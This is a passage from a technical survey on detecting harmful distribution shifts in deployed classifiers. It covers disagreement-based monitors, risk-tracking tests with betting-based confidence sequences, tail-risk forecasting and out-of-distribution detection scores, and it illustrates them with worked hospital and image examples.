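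Detectron's disagreement test would miss this shift. If the training data resemble the 800 labelled patients, 90 of the 160 cloudy films show pneumonia. A model that called all the cloudy films healthy would make 20 more training errors, and by the counting argument no amount of disagreement on Q would outweigh them. The disagreement rate would be zero on both old and new films, even though the error rate nearly tripled. The entropy version could detect the shift because the model's predictions are less confident on cloudy films, but a simple check of that confidence would detect it too.

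### Overlap between training and deployment data

Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that the critic's two goals conflict wherever p and q overlap. The critic has to agree with the deployed model on an input because it occurs in p, and disagree with it on the same input because it occurs in q. They argue that this conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree more than necessary.

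Mishra and Liu's overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy ignores inputs whose density is above a chosen threshold under both distributions. In practice, they train a domain classifier and multiply each deployment example's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the example came from q. An example that is equally likely to have come from p therefore gets half the usual weight. They report that their bounds were tighter than Rosenfeld and Garg's and remained reliable in their experiments. The formula is no tighter for a given critic, so the improvement comes from finding a less pessimistic critic.

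The new bound also assumes that the deployed model's errors within the overlap contribute no more to its error rate on q than on p, which can fail under ordinary covariate shift. In the film example, both kinds of film are common at both hospitals, so all inputs lie in the overlap for any threshold below 20%. The discrepancy outside the overlap is then zero, and the bound with unlimited data would be 10% when the true error rate is 26.9%. The practical version is less extreme because the domain classifier gives a cloudy film a 75% chance of being new, which leaves enough weight for the critic to contradict the model on cloudy films.

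### Losses that do not maximise disagreement

A critic can also fail because training minimises the wrong quantity. The disagreement discrepancy counts contradictions, and a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. All these methods therefore train with a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and no limits on the model, also maximises the true discrepancy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses of Ginsberg and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and Garg are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

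Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of input is twice as common in q as in p. If both parts of the objective have equal weight, contradicting the deployed model on this input increases the discrepancy. But the disagreement cross-entropy, combined with the usual loss on p, is lowest when the critic gives the deployed model's answer a probability of 1/3 and each of the nine others 7.4%, so the critic's top answer is still the deployed model's. With this loss, the critic fails to contradict the deployed model when it should whenever the ratio of the input's density under p to its density under q is between 1/9 and 1. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range starts at 0.56.

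Marchant and colleagues propose the loss

$$-\log\bigl(1-g_{f(x)}(x)\bigr),$$

which lowers the probability of the deployed model's answer without specifying where the rest should go. They state a theorem that this loss is consistent for any number of classes. The example above contradicts the theorem as stated. The new loss is also at its minimum when the deployed model's answer has a probability of 1/3, and it allows the remaining 2/3 to be spread evenly over the other nine classes. The critic would then minimise the loss perfectly and still agree with the deployed model. The theorem would hold if a critic counted as disagreeing whenever it gave the deployed model's answer a probability below one half.

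The new loss nevertheless worked better in the experiments. A likely reason is that its gradient raises each alternative in proportion to the probability it already has, so one alternative tends to become more probable than the others, whereas the disagreement cross-entropy evens them out.

Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. A larger discrepancy makes the error bound higher but safer, because a critic that falls short of the maximum gives a bound that may be too low. With either loss, the bound failed more often than it should have at small values of δ. When they altered half of the deployment images to push the true error above the bound, the new loss found the largest discrepancy every time.

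They also tested the new loss in Detectron, using the heart disease data with five levels of severity. The AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. The old and new losses are identical for two classes, so the flaw cannot have affected Detectron's original results on Camelyon17 and heart disease.

### Monitoring without the training data

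Detectron has to train on the original data each time it checks a deployment sample. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping that data, and a small device may lack the storage for it. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M that needs only the trained model and a list of reference values.

For each input, the network's last layer produces a normal distribution over the class scores instead of one fixed score per class. D3M's base prediction averages over this distribution. To check a sample of inputs, D3M makes many rounds of random predictions. In each round, it draws a set of scores for every input, turns them into probabilities and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. It then records the highest rate at which any round disagrees with the base predictions. Before deployment,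 D3M computes this maximum on many samples of held-out data from p. After deployment, it raises an alarm when the maximum on a new sample exceeds a high percentile of those values. Nguyen and colleagues report detection rates competitive with earlier methods, and few false alarms when a shift does not reduce accuracy.

D3M's maximum differs from the disagreement that Detectron measures because D3M draws the scores separately for each input, so a round of draws does not act as an alternative model with a consistent rule. The expected disagreement on an input is the probability that the random pick differs from the base prediction. With 100 inputs, an average disagreement probability of 10% and 1,000 rounds, the maximum would be about 20% by chance. A rise in the maximum therefore mostly reflects lower average confidence, and D3M can miss a shift where the network is confidently wrong.

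A newer monitor, CALD, is for prior-fitted networks, which take a table of labelled examples as input and predict new rows without being trained on that table. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, briefly train the network's last part to fit a small labelled set from p while contradicting its own predictions on a new batch. The loss on the labelled set stays high if the batch resembles data from p, because the two goals conflict, and falls if it does not, because the network can then do both. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is lower than it is for nearly all of 50 batches from p.

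The study included seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points and seven that did not. It tested CALD with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and used H-divergence as one of the baselines. The table shows the average results for each group of seven shifts.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
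| Confidence in the predicted class | 95% | 45% |
| H-divergence | 89% | 9% |

Batches of 128 rows gave H-divergence enough data to detect most harmful shifts, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. CALD was more selective, though its advantage over plain confidence was modest. Nguyen and colleagues also chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which a hospital would not have. They report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

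### A model class that can disagree anywhere

All these methods depend on which alternative models they consider. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. Straight-line classifiers that fit the training points all agree even on a distant group of new points, so Detectron misses the shift. Quadratic classifiers disagree on the distant group but agree on a nearby one, while polynomials of higher degree disagree on both. By Ginsberg and colleagues' definition, the nearby shift is harmless for one set of alternative models and harmful for another, even if the deployed model is the same.

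A network that can memorise its training data can also be trained to give any answer on inputs it has not seen. With enough training, Detectron's disagreement rate therefore reaches 100% on both familiar and shifted samples, and the test can no longer detect the shift. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when the rate on familiar data is around 50%. An alarm then means that, after a short period of training, the network disagrees with f more often on Q than on familiar data.

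Some evidence suggests that a classifier is more likely to be wrong on inputs where other models can easily contradict it. On CIFAR-10.1, the deployed classifier was more accurate on the images that no model had contradicted, and its accuracy on the images still uncontradicted rose with each added model.

If the critic can be any function, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound does not need the assumption, provided that the labelling rule stays the same. But the critic's largest discrepancy is then half the L1 distance between the input distributions, which does not depend on the task. If every new film is recognisable as new, the bound is at least 100%. Restricting the critic gives a useful bound but requires an assumption. When Rosenfeld and Garg reduced the critic's features to a few principal components, the bound became tighter and eventually stopped holding.

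### A changed labelling rule

Detectron, D3M and CALD all miss the earlier case in which the films stay the same but the new doctors attribute every cloudy one to another disease, raising the model's error rate from 10% to 21%. The CALD paper explicitly excludes such shifts.

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound fails too, because every critic disagrees with the model equally often on both sets of films. The discrepancy is zero, and with unlimited data the bound stays at 10%.

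Mishra and Liu give a version of the bound that allows the labelling rules to differ. It adds the lowest sum of error rates that any single model can achieve on the two hospitals' films. Here the best such model calls every film healthy. It is wrong on 12.5% of the old films and 1.25% of the new ones, so the bound becomes 10% + 13.75% = 23.75%, and the true error rate is within it. But computing the extra term requires diagnoses for the new films, and a hospital that has those can measure the model's error rate directly.

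## When a shift matters, and watching for it over time

Even when a hospital has diagnoses for its new films, it must decide how large a rise in the model's error rate calls for action, and how to keep checking as patients arrive without raising too many false alarms.

### Different, worse, and too much worse

The distributions p and q can differ without the model's risk being higher on q, and the risk can be higher on q by an amount the hospital can accept. A two-sample test of p = q checks only whether the distributions differ, and with enough data it will flag even a trivial difference.

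Suppose a blood measurement has a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals, but its mean differs by 0.01. With one million patients from each hospital, the expected z-score is

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{1/10^6+1/10^6}}\approx 7.1.$$

A score this extreme would occur by chance less than once in 600 billion samples. Yet the best rule for guessing a patient's hospital from this measurement would be right only 50.2% of the time. With 100 patients from each hospital, the expected z-score would be 0.07, and the test would almost never detect the difference.

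Testing whether the risk has risen has the same weakness. If the error rate goes from 10% to 10.2%, a test with a million patients per hospital gives a z-score of about 4.7, even though the model makes only two more errors per 1,000 patients.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore define harm with a tolerance τ. A shift is harmful to a model h if

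$$\epsilon_q(h)>\epsilon_p(h)+\tau.$$

The tolerance can also be relative, such as a 20% increase in the risk, or the user can set a fixed limit, such as an accuracy of 80%. The value of τ depends on how serious the extra errors are and how burdensome it is to withdraw or retrain the model, so statistics cannot determine it. Ginsberg and colleagues, by contrast, define harm in terms of disagreement between models.

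Two of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations show why the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In one, two classes are far apart, and the share of the second class falls from 70% to 30%. The error rate of the best classifier for the old data rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. In the other, the classes overlap, and the second class starts at 25% of the data. If its share rises to 75%, the error rate goes from 12.7% to 26.0%, but if its share falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 8.7%. If an increase of up to five percentage points is tolerable, the shift becomes harmful once the second class exceeds about 44%.

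### Repeated tests and false alarms

If a hospital runs a 5% test on a fresh batch of patients every day, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 20 independent tests at exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

Disagreement monitors such as Nguyen and colleagues' D3M have this problem too, because their threshold sets the false alarm rate for a single batch.

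Adding each day's patients to one growing sample makes the tests depend on each other, which slows the inflation of the false-alarm rate but does not stop it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a z-score recomputed forever will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if nothing has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions, explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, though its own evaluation uses simple thresholds.

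A hospital could make each test stricter than the last. One standard correction runs the i-th test at a level of 6δ/(π²i²), so that all the levels add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the twentieth test then runs at 0.0076%. This keeps the total false alarm rate at or below δ, but it doesn't account for the dependence between the tests, so it has less power to detect a real shift. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, bounds with this correction were looser at every sample size than a bound designed for continuous monitoring.

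### The risk-tracking test

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the deployment distribution to keep changing. Let $q_i$ be the distribution of the i-th new patient. The null hypothesis is that the running risk, averaged over all new patients so far, never exceeds the old risk by more than the tolerance:

$$\bar\epsilon_t(h)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_{q_i}(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_p(h)+\tau\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

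The test has three steps:

1. From held-out data from p, compute an upper confidence bound U on the old risk. It may be too low with probability at most $\delta_p$.
2. After each new diagnosis, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any t, must be at most $\delta_q$.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t>U+\tau$.

If both bounds hold, an alarm means the running risk is above the limit. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, so the probability of a false alarm at any point in the deployment is at most $\delta_p+\delta_q$. The guarantee requires independent patients and a loss with a known maximum, but it covers every kind of shift, including a changed labelling rule. If step 1 used training losses instead of held-out ones, overfitting would make U too low and cause false alarms.

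The size of the held-out sample also limits which shifts the test can find. In the simulation with overlapping classes, 1,000 held-out examples put U about 2.5 points above the measured risk. Adding the five-point tolerance gives an alarm threshold of about 20.2%. If the second class grows to half of all patients, the error rate is 19.3%, which is above the tolerated 17.7% but below the threshold. A larger held-out sample would help detect this shift, but more deployment data would not.

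Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a digit classifier on corrupted MNIST images with a tolerance of ten points. The only consistently harmful corruption was moving the digits within the image, which is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

### A bound that holds at every moment

One way to get a bound that is valid at all times is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets on each patient that the model will be wrong. After loss $z_i$, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the wealth is multiplied by

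$$1+\lambda_i(z_i-0.1),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier patients. With λ = 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct diagnosis by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then says that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, no matter how often anyone checks.

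If the true error rate is 30%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 20 patients. At 15%, a bet of λ = 2 is too large, so the wealth tends to shrink. The best constant bet, about 0.56, takes roughly 245 patients to reach 20. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is longer when the rise in risk is smaller.

The monitor computes the lower bound $L_t$ by running one betting game for each possible value of the risk and taking the lowest value not yet rejected. Podkopaev and Ramdas use this method when the deployment distribution is constant, and a different time-uniform bound when it drifts.

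### Faster monitors

The running risk rises slowly if the model's error rate increases after a long period of low error. If a model has an error rate of 10% on its first 1,000 patients and 30% afterwards, the running risk takes about another 333 patients to pass 15%, even without sampling error. If the error rate increases after 10,000 patients instead, it takes about 3,333.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses bets to test whether the current risk exceeds a fixed limit. The monitor bets only when its estimate of the recent risk is above that limit. In an experiment where images of house numbers gradually replaced ordinary photographs, using only the latest 50 losses cut the average detection delay from 563 steps to 349.

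*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on ranks instead of average losses, ranking each new prediction error among errors on earlier data. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the bets win when there is a run of unusually large errors. To avoid alarms about a mild covariate shift, WATCH reweights the earlier data to resemble the new inputs. On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, the unweighted version raised an alarm even though its prediction intervals had become more reliable, while the weighted version raised no alarm.

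WATCH, however, has no tolerance, so with enough data it can flag a change in the labelling rule that does little harm. Its null hypothesis is that the rule is unchanged and the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theorem, which originally omitted an assumption about how new data may depend on the order of past data.

When labels are scarce, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the remaining inputs. They compute the average loss against these synthetic labels and then correct it with the few true labels:

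$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(h(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\bigr)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(h(x_i),y_i\bigr)-\eta\,\ell\bigl(h(x_i),\tilde y_i\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a synthetic label, and η controls how much the estimate relies on such labels. The two terms with η cancel on average, so bad synthetic labels make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

The table gives the measured delays in steps. For WATCH the count starts at the shift, and for the other two methods it starts when the risk passes the limit.

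| Monitor | True labels per step | Experiment | Delay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timans and colleagues | 1 | house numbers replace photographs | 349 | 77 for a plain average of the last 50 losses |
| Prinster and colleagues | 1 | changed labelling rule, medical spending data | 116 | 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with zero tolerance |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1, plus 15 unlabelled inputs | increasingly noisy photographs | about 160 | about 200 with true labels only |
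| Zhang and colleagues | 1, plus 15 unlabelled inputs | harder questions for a language model | about 220 | about 250 with true labels only |

The plain average in the top row was faster because it did not allow for chance variation. Its false alarm rate exceeded the permitted 10% at 71% of the detector settings, while the betting monitor raised no false alarms. With 50 labels per step, the plain average stayed within the limit at every setting and was still faster, taking 74 steps compared with the betting monitor's 131. The betting monitor's guarantee therefore slows detection even when a simpler method would have stayed within the limit.

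WATCH's speed advantage depends on the kind of false-alarm guarantee. In a second comparison, false alarms only had to be rare on average, about one in 20,000 steps. On bike-sharing data, WATCH took 156 steps to raise an alarm, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 154.

Zhang and colleagues cut the delay by only 12% to 20%, and they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen all their delays. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the experiment with noisy photographs.

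### Tracking errors that nobody can observe

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues extend the risk-tracking test to deployments with no labels. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the deployed model's loss on each input. They use labelled held-out data to choose a threshold, and the monitor flags every new input whose predicted loss exceeds it.

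The error estimator only has to rank most high losses above most low ones, not predict the size of each loss. In tests on four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in loss, yet they flagged 40% to 90% of the high-loss cases. On the old data, at most a fifth of the flags were wrong.

The guarantee also requires that wrong flags do not become more common after deployment. The monitor can observe how often it flags an input, and it uses the old rate of wrong flags to bound the share of high losses:

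$$\Pr_q(\text{high loss})\;\ge\;\Pr_q(\text{flag})-\Pr_p(\text{flag and low loss}).$$

Suppose the estimator flags 10% of films at the old hospital. Flagged films that the model misreads make up 8% of all films, and flagged films that it reads correctly make up 2%. If the estimator flags 18% at the new hospital, the monitor's lower bound on the model's error rate is 16%, assuming that flagged films read correctly are still at most 2% of the total. But if the model still misreads four in five flagged films, the share that is both flagged and wrong is 14.4%. The assumption has then failed under an ordinary covariate shift, although the alarm is justified. If the model instead reads all the extra flagged films correctly, the share that is both flagged and wrong is still 8%, and the alarm is false. Nobody can tell these cases apart without labels.

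Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using models trained on one state's data to predict incomes in other states and years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shift began at step 3,300, and its alarms came at step 3,727 on average. Averaging the predicted losses detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

### What an average can hide

All these tests for harm depend on which risk the user chooses to track. For example, a model might have a 10% error rate for both men and women, who each make up half of the patients. If the rate falls to 2% for men and rises to 18% for women, the average is still 10%, so a monitor of average risk won't detect the change, however many labels it has.

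The average can improve even when every group does worse. Suppose the error rate is 5% for younger patients and 25% for older ones, in equal numbers, for an average of 15%. The rates then rise to 7% and 30%, but younger patients now make up 80% of the total, so the average falls to 11.6%. An identity in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives the effect of the changed mix as the change in one group's share times the difference between the groups' risks. For older patients, using the original error rates, this is −0.3 × 20 = −6 points, which outweighs the 2.6 points that the higher error rates add.

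A hospital can avoid this by tracking each group separately. With ten groups, it could allow each monitor a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the total at 5%. But each monitor then has fewer patients and a stricter threshold, so alarms take longer. The hospital must also know in advance which groups to track.

Some applications need a different measure. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit models that tracks whether the log-odds of default rise as steeply from safe borrowers to risky ones as the model predicts. It conditions on the number of defaults each month, so a recession that raises every borrower's log-odds by the same amount does not trigger it.

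### Rare but severe failures

Average risk is also a poor criterion when a few failures matter more than all the others. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give each input a risk score that measures how close a model comes to failing on it. They compare distributions by their tails, using the score that only one input in n exceeds, where n is the number of inputs in deployment. They prove that for large enough n, this tail score can differ by any amount between two distributions, even if the distributions are arbitrarily close by two common measures, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the 1-Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence averages the log ratio of their probabilities, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

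This can happen with a simple mixture. Suppose the scores under p follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and q is the same as p except that one input in a million is replaced with a rare kind whose scores lie between 100 and 101.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, in either direction | at most about 0.0001 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance | about 0.0001 |
| Score that one input in ten million exceeds under p | 16.1 |
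| Score that one input in ten million exceeds under q | 100.9 |

If the rare inputs become a thousand times rarer and their scores a hundred times higher, both measures fall to about 0.00001. In a deployment of ten billion inputs, the tail scores then differ by about 10,000.

The measures based on average risk miss the change too. If every loss is between 0 and 1, changing one input in a million can change any model's risk by at most one in a million. L-divergence, H-divergence and R-divergence are therefore all at most 0.000001, and a larger tolerance or a better estimator would not help. A sample of 10,000 inputs from q also has only about a 1% chance of including one of the rare kind.

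In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in 100 million will probably get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would include about 100.

One alternative is to extrapolate from the highest scores in the evaluation. A 2025 method by Jones and colleagues plots these scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a line, and extends it to the size of the deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast from common inputs can be accurate.

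They therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's other behaviour. The training requires scores for a large set of inputs similar to those in deployment, so it cannot prepare a model for a rare kind of input missing from that set.

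## A shifted sample and an out-of-distribution input

A rare failure may barely change an average, so a hospital may also want to check each film as it arrives. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether a single input falls outside the training distribution p, whereas a test for shift judges a whole sample. The two tasks are easy to confuse, and Grootveld and colleagues use "out-of-distribution sample detection" as another name for the two-sample test.

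Authors also differ on what counts as out of distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues apply the term to any input whose likelihood under the training distribution is close to zero. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image classifiers, considers the narrower case of images whose classes are absent from the training data. A badly blurred medical image of a disease included in the training data could meet Ginsberg and colleagues' definition, but it does not belong to a new class.

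### Ordinary cats and one image of static

Suppose a classifier's training images show ten kinds of animal in equal numbers, and every deployment image shows an ordinary cat. Twenty cats in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the training distribution p, so the sample has clearly shifted. Yet each cat resembles the cats in the training data, so no individual image is out-of-distribution.

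Suppose that one image in a deployment sample of 10,000 is pure static and the rest come from p. The static image is out of distribution, but if losses lie between 0 and 1, it changes the average loss by at most 0.0001. With an error rate of 10%, chance alone moves the average by about 0.003.

Many weak signals can also add up. Suppose a detector flags 5% of inputs from p, and it flags 80 of 1,000 deployment inputs. Without a shift, the expected count is 50, so

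$$z=\frac{80-50}{\sqrt{1000\times0.05\times0.95}}\approx4.4.$$

A count this high occurs by chance about once in 29,000 samples, so the evidence for a shift is strong. But no single flag is convincing evidence that an input is foreign. If the detector catches every foreign input, about 32 of the 80 flagged inputs are foreign and 48 are false alarms. The sample may also contain no foreign inputs, because a detector that flags 8% of cats and fewer of the other animals would give the same count on the all-cat sample.

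More deployment data make it easier to detect a shifted sample, but not to tell whether a single input is out of distribution. Suppose a score follows N(0, 1) on in-distribution inputs and N(2, 1) on out-of-distribution ones. With a 5% false alarm rate, a detector catches a single out-of-distribution input 64% of the time, even when both distributions are known exactly. At the same false alarm rate, a test on the average score of four out-of-distribution inputs detects them 99% of the time.

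### Confidence, distance and density

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold, which the analyst typically sets so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The main families of scores use the classifier's confidence, its internal features or a separate model of p.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability in 2016. This is the model's confidence in its predicted class, and the softmax function computes it from the logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of

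$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^1+e^0}=\frac{54.6}{58.3}=94\%.$$

A low maximum softmax probability suggests an out-of-distribution input. This probability is 94% for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and also for logits of 0, −3 and −4, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy score, which Zhao describes, also depends on their absolute level. Its simplest form is $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class k, and a high value suggests an out-of-distribution input. The energy is −4.07 for the first set of logits and −0.07 for the second.

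The most common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. The analyst takes the network's features e(x) just before its last layer, finds the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix Σ of the features within classes, and computes

$$\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose there are two features. Cats are centred on (0, 0) and dogs on (4, 0), and within each class the features are independent and normal, with variances 1 and 0.25. An image at (1, 2) has a squared distance of 1²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 17 from the cat centre and 25 from the dog centre. Its score is the smaller of the two, 17.

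A density score is the probability density that a generative model, fitted to the training inputs, gives to the new input. If cats and dogs are equally common, all three kinds of score can be worked out for the same images:

| Score | Image at (2, 0) | Image at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the best classifier | 50% | 98% |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4 | 17 |
| Density | 0.043 | 0.000033 |

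Only 0.02% of cats are as far from their centre as the image at (1, 2), while 13.5% are at least as far as the image at (2, 0). Yet the image at (2, 0) looks more suspicious if we judge by confidence, because it lies halfway between the classes, whereas the classifier confidently calls the image at (1, 2) a cat.

### House numbers that look more familiar than animals

Density can be higher for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones, even though it seems to be the most direct of these scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images. They measured its loss in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The average was 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of house-number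 photographs. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, SVHN images therefore averaged about 3,300 fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images.

The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and when a model trained on images of clothes was tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

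Their explanation is that SVHN has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance. For example, if a model gives a single pixel value x the distribution N(0, 1), the log density of x is −x²/2 plus a constant. Data with mean 0 and variance s² therefore have an average log density (1 − s²)/2 higher than the model's own samples. With s² = 0.8, the difference is only 0.1 per pixel value, but it adds up to 307 over 3,072 independent values.

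Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow, using an approximation and assuming equal means. They also confirmed the theory's prediction that moving an image's pixels towards grey raises its density.

### The reply from typicality

A model can almost never produce samples near its point of highest density. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre.

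Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore look for densities that are unusual in either direction. The entropy H is the average of −log p(x) over the model's own samples, and an input is typical if

$$\lvert-\log p(x)-H\rvert\le\varepsilon.$$

In the normal example, −log p(x) at the centre is 1,536 below H, or about 39 standard deviations, so this rule would reject the centre.

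The experiments applied the rule to the average log density of a batch of images, which makes it a test for shift when the batch has more than one image. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%. A plain t-test on the same log densities flagged 44% and 100% of these batches, respectively. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from flagging averages that are unusually high as well as unusually low, rather than from the details of the new test.

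A typicality test fails when out-of-distribution inputs have densities typical of the training distribution. For example, a Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same densities as new celebrity photographs, so no density threshold could separate them.

### When OOD detection is learnable

A detector has to learn from familiar inputs alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable for a set of possible situations if, in every one of them, the same algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk in its hypothesis class at a guaranteed rate.

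Let α be the share of foreign inputs in deployment, and let $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ be a rule's risks on familiar and foreign inputs. If α can take any value, learnability requires

$$\inf_h\bigl[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr]=(1-\alpha)\inf_hR_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_hR_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The training data contain no information about α, so the algorithm must find one rule that works for every α. The inequality behind H-divergence implies that the left side is never below the right side, and learnability requires the two to be equal. The Jensen form of H-divergence between the two kinds of data must therefore be zero when the labels include "familiar" and "foreign".

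This condition fails when familiar and foreign data overlap. A rule can classify either kind of data perfectly on its own by labeling every input as that kind, but no single rule can classify both perfectly if some inputs occur in both.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because a finite training sample leaves gaps that could hold either kind of input. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result is little reassurance in practice. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work in every case.

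Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the distribution. Detection is then learnable if every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, though non-overlap alone is still not enough. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example, so it never accepts a foreign one, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough for all such cases. Smooth densities without overlap give similar guarantees.

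Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that these conditions may explain why detectors do well on some benchmarks. The guarantees are less useful for raw images, since covering a region in 3,072 dimensions with small balls can take impossibly many examples.

### Do the usual scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot fix the problem. Confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

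A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. On ImageNet, confidence failed in both directions. Networks were unsure how to label in-distribution photographs that contained several objects, and they were as confident about out-of-distribution images of striped textures as about in-distribution images.

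The usual remedies also have limits. Ensembles measure uncertainty about which model is right, and this uncertainty shrinks with more familiar data, even though foreign inputs can still appear. Training a network to be unsure about a set of foreign images improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

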